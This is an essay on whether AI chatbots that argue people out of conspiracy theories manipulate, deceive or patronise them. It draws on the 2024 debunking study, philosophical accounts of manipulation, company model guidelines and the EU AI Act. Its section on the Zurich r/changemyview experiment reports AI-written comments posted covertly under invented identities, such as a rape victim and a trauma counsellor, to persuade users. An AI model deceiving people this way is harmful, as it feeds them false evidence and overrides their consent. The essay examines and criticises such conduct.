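The researchers are the obvious candidates for the people whose intentions matter. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, suggests treating AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television. A radio has no intentions, so what sort of influence a broadcast is depends on the intentions of the people who make it.

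McKenna adapts a definition of rational persuasion by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Under this definition, persuasion is rational when the persuader brings someone to an attitude solely by giving them reasons, the person adopts the attitude because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all this. The researchers come close to meeting these conditions. They hypothesised that previous corrections had failed for lack of good counterevidence, so they had to care whether people received reasons, and a dialogue that lowered belief through flattery would have been useless to them.

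The word "solely" causes some difficulty, since the model also thanked people and praised their openness. A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't know which reasons the model would give. McKenna thinks it may be enough if the people behind the technology intend others to be persuaded by some reasons or other. That is plausible when the reasons turn out to be good. But nobody on the research team chose the argument about Meta's board, and if that argument is poor, the team's good intentions don't make it better.

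So it also matters how much care the researchers took. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. The researchers took some care by hiring a fact-checker, though fact-checking is better suited to catching falsehoods than paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

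Suppose a social media company later adopts the same chatbot and judges it only by how far it lowers users' belief ratings. If an update replaced half of the evidence with flattery and the ratings fell just as far, the company would be satisfied. In Klenk's sense, the company would be manipulating its users even before the update, while the chatbot was still sending the researchers' original arguments.

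The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick a chatbot's replies is a real example of this kind of selection. It picked replies for their predicted effect. Many of them were probably full of evidence, but the model would have picked a reply that gave no reasons if that reply had scored higher.

The prompt is good evidence of what its writer was willing to allow. An instruction to persuade people effectively does not limit the AI's methods. A requirement to be truthful rules out lies, which is a large improvement, but still allows paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Only an instruction to describe the state of the evidence makes giving people reasons the goal.

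### Can an AI manipulate without intentions?

If manipulation requires intentions and language models have none, then only the people behind a model can manipulate anyone. Both premises have some support. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal study of chatbots, describes manipulation as involving an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so, and deniability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them in certain contexts.

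The conclusion is awkward, because a model might flatter and mislead someone in ways that none of its makers intended or foresaw. It would be strange if the same messages were manipulation when a person wrote them but not when a machine did. Ordinary usage is also looser than this definition. We call small children manipulative, though they can hardly have elaborate plans. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and it seems fair to call the gifts manipulative, even though she never consciously intends this effect.

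*Interpersonal Manipulation* separates two questions about a manipulator's aim. The first is whether the manipulator must be conscious of the aim at the time, and Joan's case suggests not. The second is whether the aim must be to put someone in a *faulty* state of mind, or only in a particular one. If a particular one is enough, a system that reliably pushes people towards one belief already has something like the required aim.

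*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* takes a similar line and concentrates on non-accidental influence, a category meant to include recommender systems and generative AI. If a chatbot's joke happens to remind you of an old friend and you ring her, the chatbot has influenced you by accident. The influence is clearly non-accidental when a model is instructed to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories and does so across thousands of conversations.

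On the careless-influence account, influence is manipulative unless the influencer aims to reveal reasons. Klenk once doubted that machines could do this, on the grounds that most of them couldn't even grasp causes. If they can't, nearly everything a chatbot does to persuade people is manipulative by default. This doubt looks dated for language models, since the debunking models routinely identified what a participant thought was evidence and explained why it wasn't. But a model could give relevant reasons without giving them because they are reasons, so the problem doesn't disappear entirely.

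In practice, we can avoid this problem by looking at how a model behaves when its circumstances change. If it stops making a claim when shown that the claim is false, and keeps using evidence even when flattery works better, it behaves as though it cares about giving people reasons. GPT-5.2 showed part of this pattern when it declined to promote most of the conspiracy theories it was given. GPT-4o did not show it, because it would argue for or against them.

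The philosopher Christian Tarsney is sceptical of "as if" intentions, because a system may push people consistently in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent set of aims. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes looking at the effect on the listener instead of the speaker's mind. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move someone's belief further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have seen all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think. Tarsney uses "manipulative" for the same kind of effect on choices, so a debunking dialogue, which targets beliefs, would mostly be a candidate for deception.

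Suppose a woman rates her belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory at 70 points, and would settle on 50 if she had read everything and thought it over. A dialogue that takes her to 40 brings her closer to that view, from 20 points away to 10. One that takes her to 20 leaves her 30 points away, farther than when she started, and is deceptive if it tends to have that effect, even if every sentence in it is accurate. This clarifies the worry that a debunker can go too far.

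Researchers could in principle test this by measuring people's beliefs before the dialogue, after it, and again after something close to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model. The long course on elections that Stagnaro and colleagues gave to conservative Republicans is perhaps the nearest thing so far. It raised their confidence in elections. A debunking dialogue about election fraud would push them in the same direction, so the result is modest evidence that such a dialogue isn't deceptive in Tarsney's sense, although the researchers chose what the course contained.

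Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions include information and time but don't guarantee good reasoning, so a very committed believer might read everything about the moon landings, think for a year, and remain certain that NASA faked them. Strangely, a dialogue that made this person less certain would then count as deceptive under Tarsney's proposal, even though it brought them closer to the truth. Tarsney accepts a standard based on what people themselves would endorse because the alternative is to let AI developers or regulators decide what everyone ought to believe.

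Unlike Klenk's account, the proposal also fails to distinguish an honest persuader from an indifferent one when their messages have the same effect.

### The same sentence from two senders

Suppose Maria and Tom each run a debunking chatbot, and both chatbots tell a doubter that a rod held out the flag on the moon. Maria uses this reply because it is true and explains what the doubter saw, and she would remove it if it turned out to be false. Tom uses it because it lowered belief in the conspiracy more than any of the other replies he tested, out of a hundred. He would have used a doctored photograph if that had worked better. On Klenk's account, Tom manipulates people and Maria doesn't, although the doubters read the same words.

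One could argue that the difference lies only in Tom's character. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. We may not admire his motive, but he hasn't cheated his customers. Similarly, Tom has given his reader a true and relevant reason, and it is hard to see how a motive she doesn't know about could make that reason worse.

This seems correct for some arguments. If Tom's chatbot argues that a steel beam can give way without melting, the reader can follow the reasoning herself, and Tom's motives don't affect the logic.

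The rod is different, because the reader has to take Tom's word for it. Suppose she starts out thinking it's as likely as not that there was a rod. If Maria would say there was one in 95 percent of cases where there was and 5 percent of cases where there wasn't, then hearing it from her should make the reader 95 percent confident. If Tom would say so in 95 percent of cases either way, hearing it from him should leave her at 50 percent. She can't see this difference, so she will probably believe them equally. If she hears it from Tom, her belief is true, but she is much more confident than his word justifies, and he is relying on that.

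So the persuader's aim matters most where the listener has to rely on trust. But Maria's advantage is that she reliably drops false claims, and Tom could gain much of that advantage without coming to care about the truth. If he worked for an organisation that checked every claim and refused to publish misleading ones, his readers could reasonably trust what he sent. People could also reasonably trust an AI model with no intentions at all, provided that something in its training or supervision reliably made it drop false claims.

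The reader would still need a way to tell which kind of sender she is dealing with. Tarsney suggests, among other things, that AI-generated text should carry a record of the prompt that produced it. A participant in the 2024 experiment would then have seen, next to the explanation of the flag, the instruction telling the model to "very effectively persuade" them.

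## Do people have to know and agree that they are being persuaded?

Participants in the 2024 experiment never saw the instruction for the model to persuade them. On one influential account of manipulation, this kind of concealment makes influence manipulative, even when the message is accurate and the result is good.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that the deepest harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy rather than their finances. They define manipulation as hidden influence. If someone argues with you, pays you or even threatens you, you still make the decision knowing how they are trying to influence you. A manipulator interferes with the decision without your noticing, so you carry out their plan and think it was your own.

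They illustrate this elsewhere with an example. Suppose you love martinis but worry about your weight, and you agree that you shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. The articles are accurate and you approve of the result, but on this account your friends manipulated you, because they hid what they were doing. If they had openly waved a martini in front of you, they would only have been tempting you. The example is awkward for defenders of debunking, because the articles have most of the features they would cite in favour of debunking.

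The influence in a debunking dialogue is easy to see. Someone who doubts the moon landings and reads several hundred words on why they were real can tell that the AI disagrees with them. But influence can count as hidden even when people see it, if they are misled about its purpose. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet reasonably assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed those officials in the hope that smokers would take up drinking, smokers could complain of manipulation even though the warnings were just as visible.

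People who think a debunking model is neutral may make a similar mistake. When a well-informed and impartial party disagrees with you, the disagreement is some evidence that you are wrong. The 2024 model would have disagreed with any theory, so its disagreement was almost no evidence that a particular theory was wrong. Its arguments could still be good, but participants who thought it was neutral had reason to give them more credit than they deserved.

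### Manipulation in plain view

Klenk objects that some manipulation is open. Janice's father openly uses a guilt trip to stop her going to New York. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As she approaches 30, she starts seeing more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts about not having children.

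Susser and colleagues say that when people know about an influence, it is coercion if they can't resist it, and if they could have resisted, they have simply acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits Zaire very well. Nobody forced her to do anything, and a doubt that comes from seeing a hundred prams is hardly a response to a reason, even a bad one.

Klenk also points out that the hidden-influence view oddly makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then on this view the salesman has not manipulated him. The view also suggests that the remedy is to train buyers rather than restrain salesmen. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they separately define manipulative *practices* as strategies that one should expect to manipulate people, whether or not they succeed. They can therefore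 criticise the salesman's methods even when he fails.

Klenk seems right that disclosure doesn't make every influence acceptable. A chatbot that announced it was going to make you feel guilty until you gave up your theory would be open about its aim and still manipulative. But even if concealment doesn't define manipulation, people have good reason to want to know a speaker's aim, because it helps them decide how far to trust the claims they can't check.

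### What participants were told

According to Costello and colleagues' description of their data, participants in the 2024 study agreed to take part in research by moving on from a consent screen to the next page. The screen explained that participation was voluntary and that the researchers might share the data after removing identifying information. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classed the studies as minimal risk and exempt.

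Costello and colleagues also told participants that they would be talking to an AI. Earlier research had typically found people less receptive to persuasion when it was labeled as coming from an AI, so telling participants could have weakened the effect, but the researchers wanted to "avoid deception". Afterwards they debriefed everyone and explained the limitations of AI models.

The explanation participants received of the AI's aim is less satisfactory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues give the exact wording for a version of the dialogue that closely repeats the 2024 procedure. Participants read that they would talk with an advanced AI about "some of the events or topics" they had already answered questions about. The stated purpose was to see how humans and AI "can engage around complicated topics". They also read that they should be open and honest and that the AI was neutral,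 as in the original study.

So people could guess the topic, but the screen did not warn them that the AI would argue against their belief. The stated purpose is true, but it leaves out what a participant would probably most want to know, which brings it close to paltering. The word "neutral" is harder to defend. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, people in the control group who were going to argue about cats and dogs read that the purpose was to see how AI can "debate with human beings", but people who were going to argue about their own conspiracy theory were not told about debate.

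Psychologists often withhold the aim of an experiment, because people who know it may try to please the researchers or resist them. That worry was reasonable in early 2024, but it is a weaker excuse now that the dialogue has worked about as well with its goal announced. Participants would also have realised what the AI was doing when they read its first reply, and they could have left, although people paid for a survey have a reason to stay.

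### Is consent to a study consent to persuasion?

One could reply that the participants' consent hardly matters, because nobody needs permission to disagree. If a colleague tells you that NASA faked the moon landings, you can explain why you disagree without asking first. Surgeons need consent because the patient can't assess or stop the operation while it is happening. An argument normally has an effect only if the reader finds it convincing, and the reader can stop reading at any time.

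This is a good defence of arguments that people can assess for themselves, like the point that steel can give way without melting. It is less convincing when they have to take the AI's word for something, because they are then relying on an idea of what the AI is that the researchers gave them. Suppose a woman agrees to meet a financial adviser who turns out to be a salesman on commission. She is free to ignore his advice, but she didn't consent to a sales pitch, and she would have grounds for complaint even if he sold her a good pension.

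Requiring people to consent to the outcome would be too much, because nobody can sensibly agree in advance to give up a belief before hearing the arguments against it. People can, however, agree to hear those arguments from someone whose aim they know. The version of the dialogue that disclosed its aim did so with one extra sentence on the screen.

A debriefing comes too late to supply that consent, but it can still help people reconsider how much weight to give to what they heard. Showing them the model's instructions would help more with this than telling them that AI models make mistakes.

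### The experiment on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview provides an almost opposite case. It has 3.8 million users, who post opinions they accept may be flawed and ask others to argue with them (Ho, 2025). From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The team posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers later disclosed 34 accounts, 21 of which Reddit had removed (Pursuit, *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*).

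The forum's volunteer moderators described the design in an announcement preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). One language model inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Another received these guesses along with the post and wrote a reply. The replies were thus tailored to each user with information they had not offered for that purpose. The researchers wrote none of the comments, but they read each one before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful.

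Comments written as several invented people passed that check. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment it wrote as a man who had been abused at 15 by a woman of 22. The moderators also say that the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

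A draft of the results apparently found the AI's posts three to six times more persuasive than human ones, judging by the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The researchers never published the draft, so the figure deserves little weight. It also doesn't measure how much of the advantage came from good arguments. The AI could invent whatever experience suited its argument, while most human users presumably had only their own, though they can lie too.

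The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum itself and asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

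The researchers first argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before such studies. But the university also called the risks minimal and the insights important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers had not followed recommendations from the committee, according to a later story excerpted in Retraction Watch's *Genentech authors flip PNAS study from corrected to retracted*. They eventually apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, while Reddit considered legal action, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

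### What each group was missing

In one respect the Reddit users had consented to more than the participants in the 2024 study, because they had asked strangers to try to change their minds.

| Setting | Agreed to take part in research | Knew it was an AI | Knew the other side would try to change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Yes | Yes | Not told beforehand |
| Version that announced the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
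| r/changemyview | No | No | Yes |

Consent to persuasion does not seem to be all that matters, because by that standard the Zurich experiment would, implausibly, come out better than the original debunking study. The most obvious problem with the Zurich experiment is the lying. When someone writes that they survived a rape and draws a conclusion about the law from it, the experience is part of their evidence. An invented experience is therefore false evidence, like a forged document, and users who gave it weight were reasoning sensibly but had been deceived.

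Even if the AI had invented nothing and made only accurate arguments, users would have had reason to object to not being told it was an AI. They had chosen a forum that bans undisclosed AI, and some spent time writing careful answers to a bot, thinking it was a person who might change their mind. One reader of Retraction Watch's story argued that this shouldn't bother anyone, because the words have the same effect whoever wrote them and everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. That is plausible for an argument that readers can follow and check, but it doesn't account for the time users spent replying.

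Disclosure would have made it unfeasible to measure the effect of undisclosed bots, but the researchers could still have asked the forum for permission first. The moderators say they would have refused. Another of Retraction Watch's readers mentions the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a *type* of secret without hearing the details. For example, the public can accept that armies keep their plans secret without seeing the plans. Users could similarly have voted on whether to allow some undisclosed experiments, and the likelihood that they would have said no is a poor reason for not asking them.

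Other researchers have avoided the problem. The moderators point out that OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on users who hadn't consented.

### Chatbots, search results and uninvited replies

Costello and colleagues suggested several uses for debunking AI outside the laboratory, which differ a good deal in what people would know and agree to. A chatbot that people seek out is the easiest to defend. Visitors to debunkbot.com, for example, can tell from the name what it does. To encourage believers to use such a chatbot, the researchers suggest measures such as disclosing the model's prompt and clearly labelling its sources, which would also help with consent.

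They also propose that a search for a conspiracy theory could bring up an AI-written summary of accurate information, tailored to the search, with an invitation to respond. Someone who types "was the moon landing real" has invited an answer, including one they won't like. But they asked what is true, and they probably expect the search engine to have no stake in the answer. Instructing the model to debunk would take advantage of that expectation. It would be safer to instruct it to describe the evidence. The invitation could then include a plain description of what the AI will do if the user accepts.

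The most intrusive proposal is for AI accounts to reply to people who share inaccurate conspiracy theories on social media, for the benefit of both the poster and anyone reading. The poster hasn't asked for this, but people who post in public can expect replies, and a human wouldn't need permission to correct them. The poster and onlookers can reasonably demand to know that the account is an AI, who runs it and what it is for. The operator may be tempted to leave this out, because vaccine sceptics changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to a human. An honest label might make the replies less effective, but the operator should accept that, because a person who would have dismissed the reply if they had known its source has not agreed to hear from that source.

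### What companies and the law require

Anthropic comes close to the hidden-influence account in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic forbids Claude to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and writes that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This treats concealment as a warning sign, not as a definition of manipulation, so Klenk's objection that some manipulation is open does not apply. A debunking dialogue could pass this test if the people running it were willing to disclose its aim.

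Anthropic also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the business using the model tells it to. That is a useful minimum, but few people would think to ask on a forum where everyone assumes the other users are human.

In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models never to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda. It counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. The reply about Meta's board might well be selective. But the agenda in a debunking dialogue belongs to the researchers, so a rule about the model's *own* agenda may not cover it.

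Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An accurate dialogue about the moon landings would almost certainly fall outside it. In the Act's preamble, the legislators include techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so they agree with Klenk on this point.

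A separate provision, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI account that replied to someone's post about the moon landings would have to identify itself as an AI, but this provision wouldn't require it to reveal that it had been instructed to change the person's mind. The 2024 dialogues would have met the requirement even though they described the AI as neutral.

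## Can accurate persuasion still be paternalistic?

A debunking chatbot could tell users that it is an AI and that it will argue against their theory, make only accurate claims, and give a fair picture of the evidence. A user might still find it patronising. McKenna (2025) argues in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* that a method can be good at changing minds rationally without being permissible, and that paternalism is one possible reason.

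Paternalism usually means interfering with someone for their own good, as when a friend hides your cigarettes. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving people reasons can also be paternalistic. Philosophers have often assumed that it can't be, since people are free to reject the reasons.

### Peter and Claire

In Tsai's main example, Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and PhD programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts she will consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to changing his mind.

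Even if everything Peter shows Claire is accurate, Tsai thinks he has treated her paternalistically. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) sets out Tsai's three conditions, which are meant to be jointly sufficient for paternalism. Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence herself, he conveys that distrust to her, and he intrudes on her thinking, so that her decision is less fully her own.

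Several philosophers explain Peter's fault differently. Galley objects to how much evidence Peter gives, when he gives it, how certain he sounds and his refusal to listen, none of which is essential to giving reasons. If Peter had mentioned one article Claire might have missed and had been willing to hear her case for philosophy, there would be little to object to. In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) also argues that the example falls short of ideal rational persuasion. In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, Davis (2017) accepts Tsai's conclusion but thinks such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, it matters a great deal whether Claire wanted her father's advice.

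These objections narrow Tsai's claim more than they refute it. Many real persuaders cite too many statistics and have no intention of listening, and a model instructed to debunk can easily do the same.

### Does the dialogue treat people as Peter treats Claire?

Costello and colleagues ran their experiments to test a hypothesis rather than to look after the participants, so Tsai's condition about motive doesn't strictly apply to them. It would apply more easily to a health agency that used the same chatbot to help believers. But the chatbot's use implies only fairly mild distrust of believers. The hypothesis was that they had never seen a good answer to their own evidence. This implies doubt about what they had gathered, but considerable trust in their ability to weigh it. Galley points out that everyone has limited time, attention and resources for gathering evidence. Telling people something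 about steel that they had no occasion to look up is hardly an insult.

Whether the dialogue conveys distrust is more complicated, because honesty about its aim can add to that impression. A chatbot that announces it will try to persuade you that your belief is untrue also tells you that somebody thinks you are mistaken. Hiding the aim would spare your feelings for a while, but you would have more to resent if you found out. A better way to soften the message, which Galley takes from Tsai, is to hedge and acknowledge that the decision is yours. The 2024 model's praise for people's openness was perhaps an attempt at this, but it seems a little insincere when the model's instructions don't allow it to be equally open.

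Tailoring may also add to the insult. Tsai observes in *Paternalism and intimate relationships* that hearing an official announce that Americans need to save more money is different from hearing your in-laws say that *you* do. A leaflet about the moon landings addresses people in general, as the official does, while a debunking dialogue addresses one person's mistakes. Answering someone's own reasons takes them seriously, but it also makes it harder for them to think that the criticism is meant for somebody else.

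Tsai argues that friends and partners may sometimes interfere where a stranger may not, because of their shared history and mutual trust. A chatbot has no such history with the person it is correcting.

The comparison with Peter is weakest on intrusion. Claire had hardly begun to think about her choice, while participants in the 2024 study had mostly named old theories and had written out their evidence before the model replied. The dialogues about the attempt on Donald Trump's life are closer to Peter's case, since the earliest took place three days after the shooting. Claire also has the authority to choose her own career, whereas nobody has the authority to decide whether astronauts landed on the Moon. Hearing an objection doesn't take away people's authority over their own thinking.

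The strongest resemblance between Tsai's example and these dialogues is that Peter won't let Claire persuade him, just as a model instructed to debunk a belief can't be persuaded by the user. A model instructed to describe the state of the evidence would be easier to defend against Tsai's charge of paternalism, as long as it could conclude that the user was right.

Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, raises a different problem. People maintain some beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. A persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive to what they mean to the person. Mentioning them ("you only think this because your friends do") is rude, and quietly working on them treats the person like a puppet. Marshall broadly favours persuasion, and claims only that there is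 a presumption against it in such cases and that informed consent can remove the disrespect.

Debunking dialogues mostly ignore people's personal reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. This matters little for someone who casually doubts the moon landings, but it may be tactless towards the participants who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

### Improving beliefs without asking

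Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how someone forms beliefs, without asking them, in order to make their beliefs better. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991. Joshi's *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* retells Goldman's central example, in which a judge keeps certain evidence from a jury. A defendant's earlier conviction for burglary may be some evidence that he committed the burglary he is now charged with, but jurors may give it far too much weight. If so, they will reach the truth more often without it, and the judge excludes it without asking whether they want to hear it.

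In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends such interference by arguing that people struggle to notice their reasoning errors, and to correct them even when they do. Overconfident people will probably also be overconfident about not needing help, so we can't rely on people to volunteer for correction. This argument fits debunking chatbots fairly well, since few committed believers are likely to seek one out. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (2022) discusses epistemic paternalism as a proposed response to COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

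A dialogue isn't epistemic paternalism if the user knows its aim and agrees to it. The 2024 study came closer to paternalism, since participants agreed to a conversation without knowing that the model would try to correct them. Even so, the model supplied evidence, whereas Goldman's judge withholds it. A model would be doing what the judge does if it left out that NASA erased its original recordings of the Apollo 11 broadcast because a doubter would make too much of it. That would be paternalistic even if the omission made the doubter's beliefs more accurate.

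An obvious problem with Ahlstrom-Vij's defence is that the people who interfere also reason badly, and may be overconfident in judging both other people's errors and their own. Institutions can reduce this problem. Courts publish their rules of evidence, lawyers for both sides argue about how to apply them, and a higher court can overrule the judge. A company that writes a secret prompt for its chatbot has none of these checks. In *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, Croce uses the interferer's virtues to determine who may interfere, and extends this account to groups and institutions. For an AI company, these virtues would presumably include a willingness to admit mistakes as well as the ability to build an accurate model.

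Joshi objects that most would-be epistemic paternalists don't know enough to be justified. One reason to agree is that beliefs are connected, so it is hard to change one without changing others. The 2024 dialogues, for example, also lowered belief in theories that nobody had discussed. The researchers knew those theories were false, but a debunker outside the laboratory often won't know what else a conversation will change.

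Ahlstrom-Vij also holds that interference is justified only if the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs. An instruction to argue against every conspiracy theory fails this condition if a few people believe true ones, as the participants who named MKULTRA did.

### Who decides which beliefs need correcting?

In *Conspiracy Theories* (2009), the American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule proposed that governments try to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They argued that many believers are rational but know very little beyond what other believers tell them. They suggested "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents and their allies would enter chat rooms, social networks and even meetings to raise doubts about a theory's facts and logic. The agents might do this openly, or anonymously and under false identities, though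 Sunstein and Vermeule recognised that secret participation could backfire if discovered.

Their diagnosis is much like that of Costello and colleagues. But an agent with a false identity deprives people of information they need to judge how far to trust the argument. The scheme would also be a conspiracy itself, because officials would be secretly working together on a matter of public interest. A group member who suspected the agent of working for the government would hold a true conspiracy theory, and the agent's job might include persuading him to abandon it.

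Sunstein and Vermeule had in mind only false and harmful theories, and they assumed a government with good motives. That is a lot to assume, since governments have used similar methods for worse purposes. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI's COINTELPRO programme secretly infiltrated and disrupted American political groups, including civil rights organisations. In 2024, Reuters reported that the American military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to make people in the Philippines distrust a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine.

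Language models make such schemes more practical because a government would not have to pay a person to sit in each chat room.

### Can we dismiss conspiracy theories as a class?

A debunker could avoid judging particular theories by treating all conspiracy theories as false, which is close to what the 2024 instructions did. The philosopher Charles Pigden argued in 2007 that a policy of disbelieving conspiracy theories would be "the epistemic equivalent of self-mutilation", because so much of history consists of conspiracies. Anyone who applied it consistently would have to doubt that a group of senators plotted to kill Julius Caesar, or that Richard Nixon's aides tried to cover up the Watergate burglary. Pigden suspects that people apply the policy only to theories they dislike. M R. X. Dentith, another philosopher, likewise holds that we have to judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence,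 a view called particularism. Generalists think we can be suspicious of conspiracy theories as a class.

This dispute is partly about how to define "conspiracy theory". Pigden counts any theory that involves a conspiracy, including the ones in history textbooks. Douglas and Sutton's narrower definition excludes the plot against Caesar because everyone accepts that it happened. A generalist can reasonably say that most of the theories left under that definition are false. If one in a hundred of the theories people name is true, a model that argues against all of them will be right 99% of the time, more often than most human advisers.

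But the narrower class also includes every true conspiracy that hasn't yet come to light, and mistakes about those may be unusually harmful. Doubting the moon landings rarely hurts anyone, whereas persuading people that a real cover-up is imaginary helps the people responsible for it. So the generalist's argument supports starting out sceptical, but not settling the answer before looking at the evidence.

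Debunking dialogues combine the two views oddly. The instructions are generalist, since they treat any theory as mistaken, but the replies address the particular evidence, as a particularist would want. An obvious improvement is to have the model assess the theory before deciding whether to argue against it. GPT-4 Turbo could already recognise the true theories that a few participants named, but those were in the historical record. A true theory that the record still contradicts would be harder to recognise.

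### A believer who was right

Suppose a debunking chatbot had existed in April 2013. A woman tells it that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is secretly collecting the phone records of millions of ordinary Americans. Her evidence is a 2006 USA Today report that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth were giving the NSA their customers' call records.

The chatbot could have given her an impressive reply. A month earlier, a senator had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper had answered "No, sir" and "Not wittingly". Verizon and BellSouth had denied the 2006 story, and USA Today had later said it couldn't confirm their involvement. A programme that large would also have required many people to keep quiet. A fact-checker could have confirmed that the officials and companies had said these things. If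 she had responded like the average participant in 2024, her belief might have fallen from about 80 to about 65.

In June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon company to give the agency its call records daily. Clapper apologised for an answer he called "clearly erroneous".

The chatbot in this story doesn't lie, and it answers the woman's own evidence, but it treats the denials as much better evidence than they are. If officials would deny a secret programme whether or not it existed, their denial is almost no evidence either way. A model can usually rely on official sources in ordinary disputes, but in a conspiracy theory those sources are often the accused. The case for the moon landings doesn't have this weakness, because scientists outside NASA and outside the United States have studied the rocks.

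A better reply would have separated the denials from the independent evidence. It would have included a former AT&T technician's description of a secret room for copying internet traffic, and stated that outsiders couldn't settle the question. The woman might then have stayed near 80, or gone up. An instruction to describe the state of the evidence would have allowed this reply but not guaranteed it, since a model can give officials' statements too much weight even without being instructed to.

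The mistake would also have spread further than a human's. If a friend had talked the woman out of her suspicion, other people would have kept asking questions, but a popular chatbot would have made much the same case to everyone who raised the subject, including the people most likely to press for an investigation.

### When a belief harms other people

Defenders of debunking can reply that it is often meant to protect someone other than the believer. In one of Galley's examples, a university professor called David meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who thinks the government has falsified the science on vaccines. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. If David argues with her for the child's sake, his aim isn't paternalistic towards her. The same is true of someone who argues against antisemitic theories to protect Jews.

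This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it covers only some theories. Doubting the moon landings, for example, seems to harm no one else. The answer also justifies the aim but not the method. Peter would have been just as closed-minded if he had worried about Claire's future students instead of Claire. Someone also still has to decide which beliefs are harmful, which was the difficulty with Sunstein and Vermeule's proposal.

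Honest argument may not need to be justified by preventing harm to others. John Stuart Mill held that society may compel people only to prevent such harm, but as Cholbi (2016) notes, he counted reasoning and persuading among the permissible ways to influence someone. You may try to argue a friend out of smoking even if he smokes alone. Harm to others matters more when an AI debunker does something that people could otherwise refuse, such as replying after they have asked it to stop. Anyone who uses harm to others to justify this should be able to show that the method prevents that harm. The debunking experiments measured beliefs and stated intentions, so they don't show how many children get vaccinated as a result.

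### Giving up on someone

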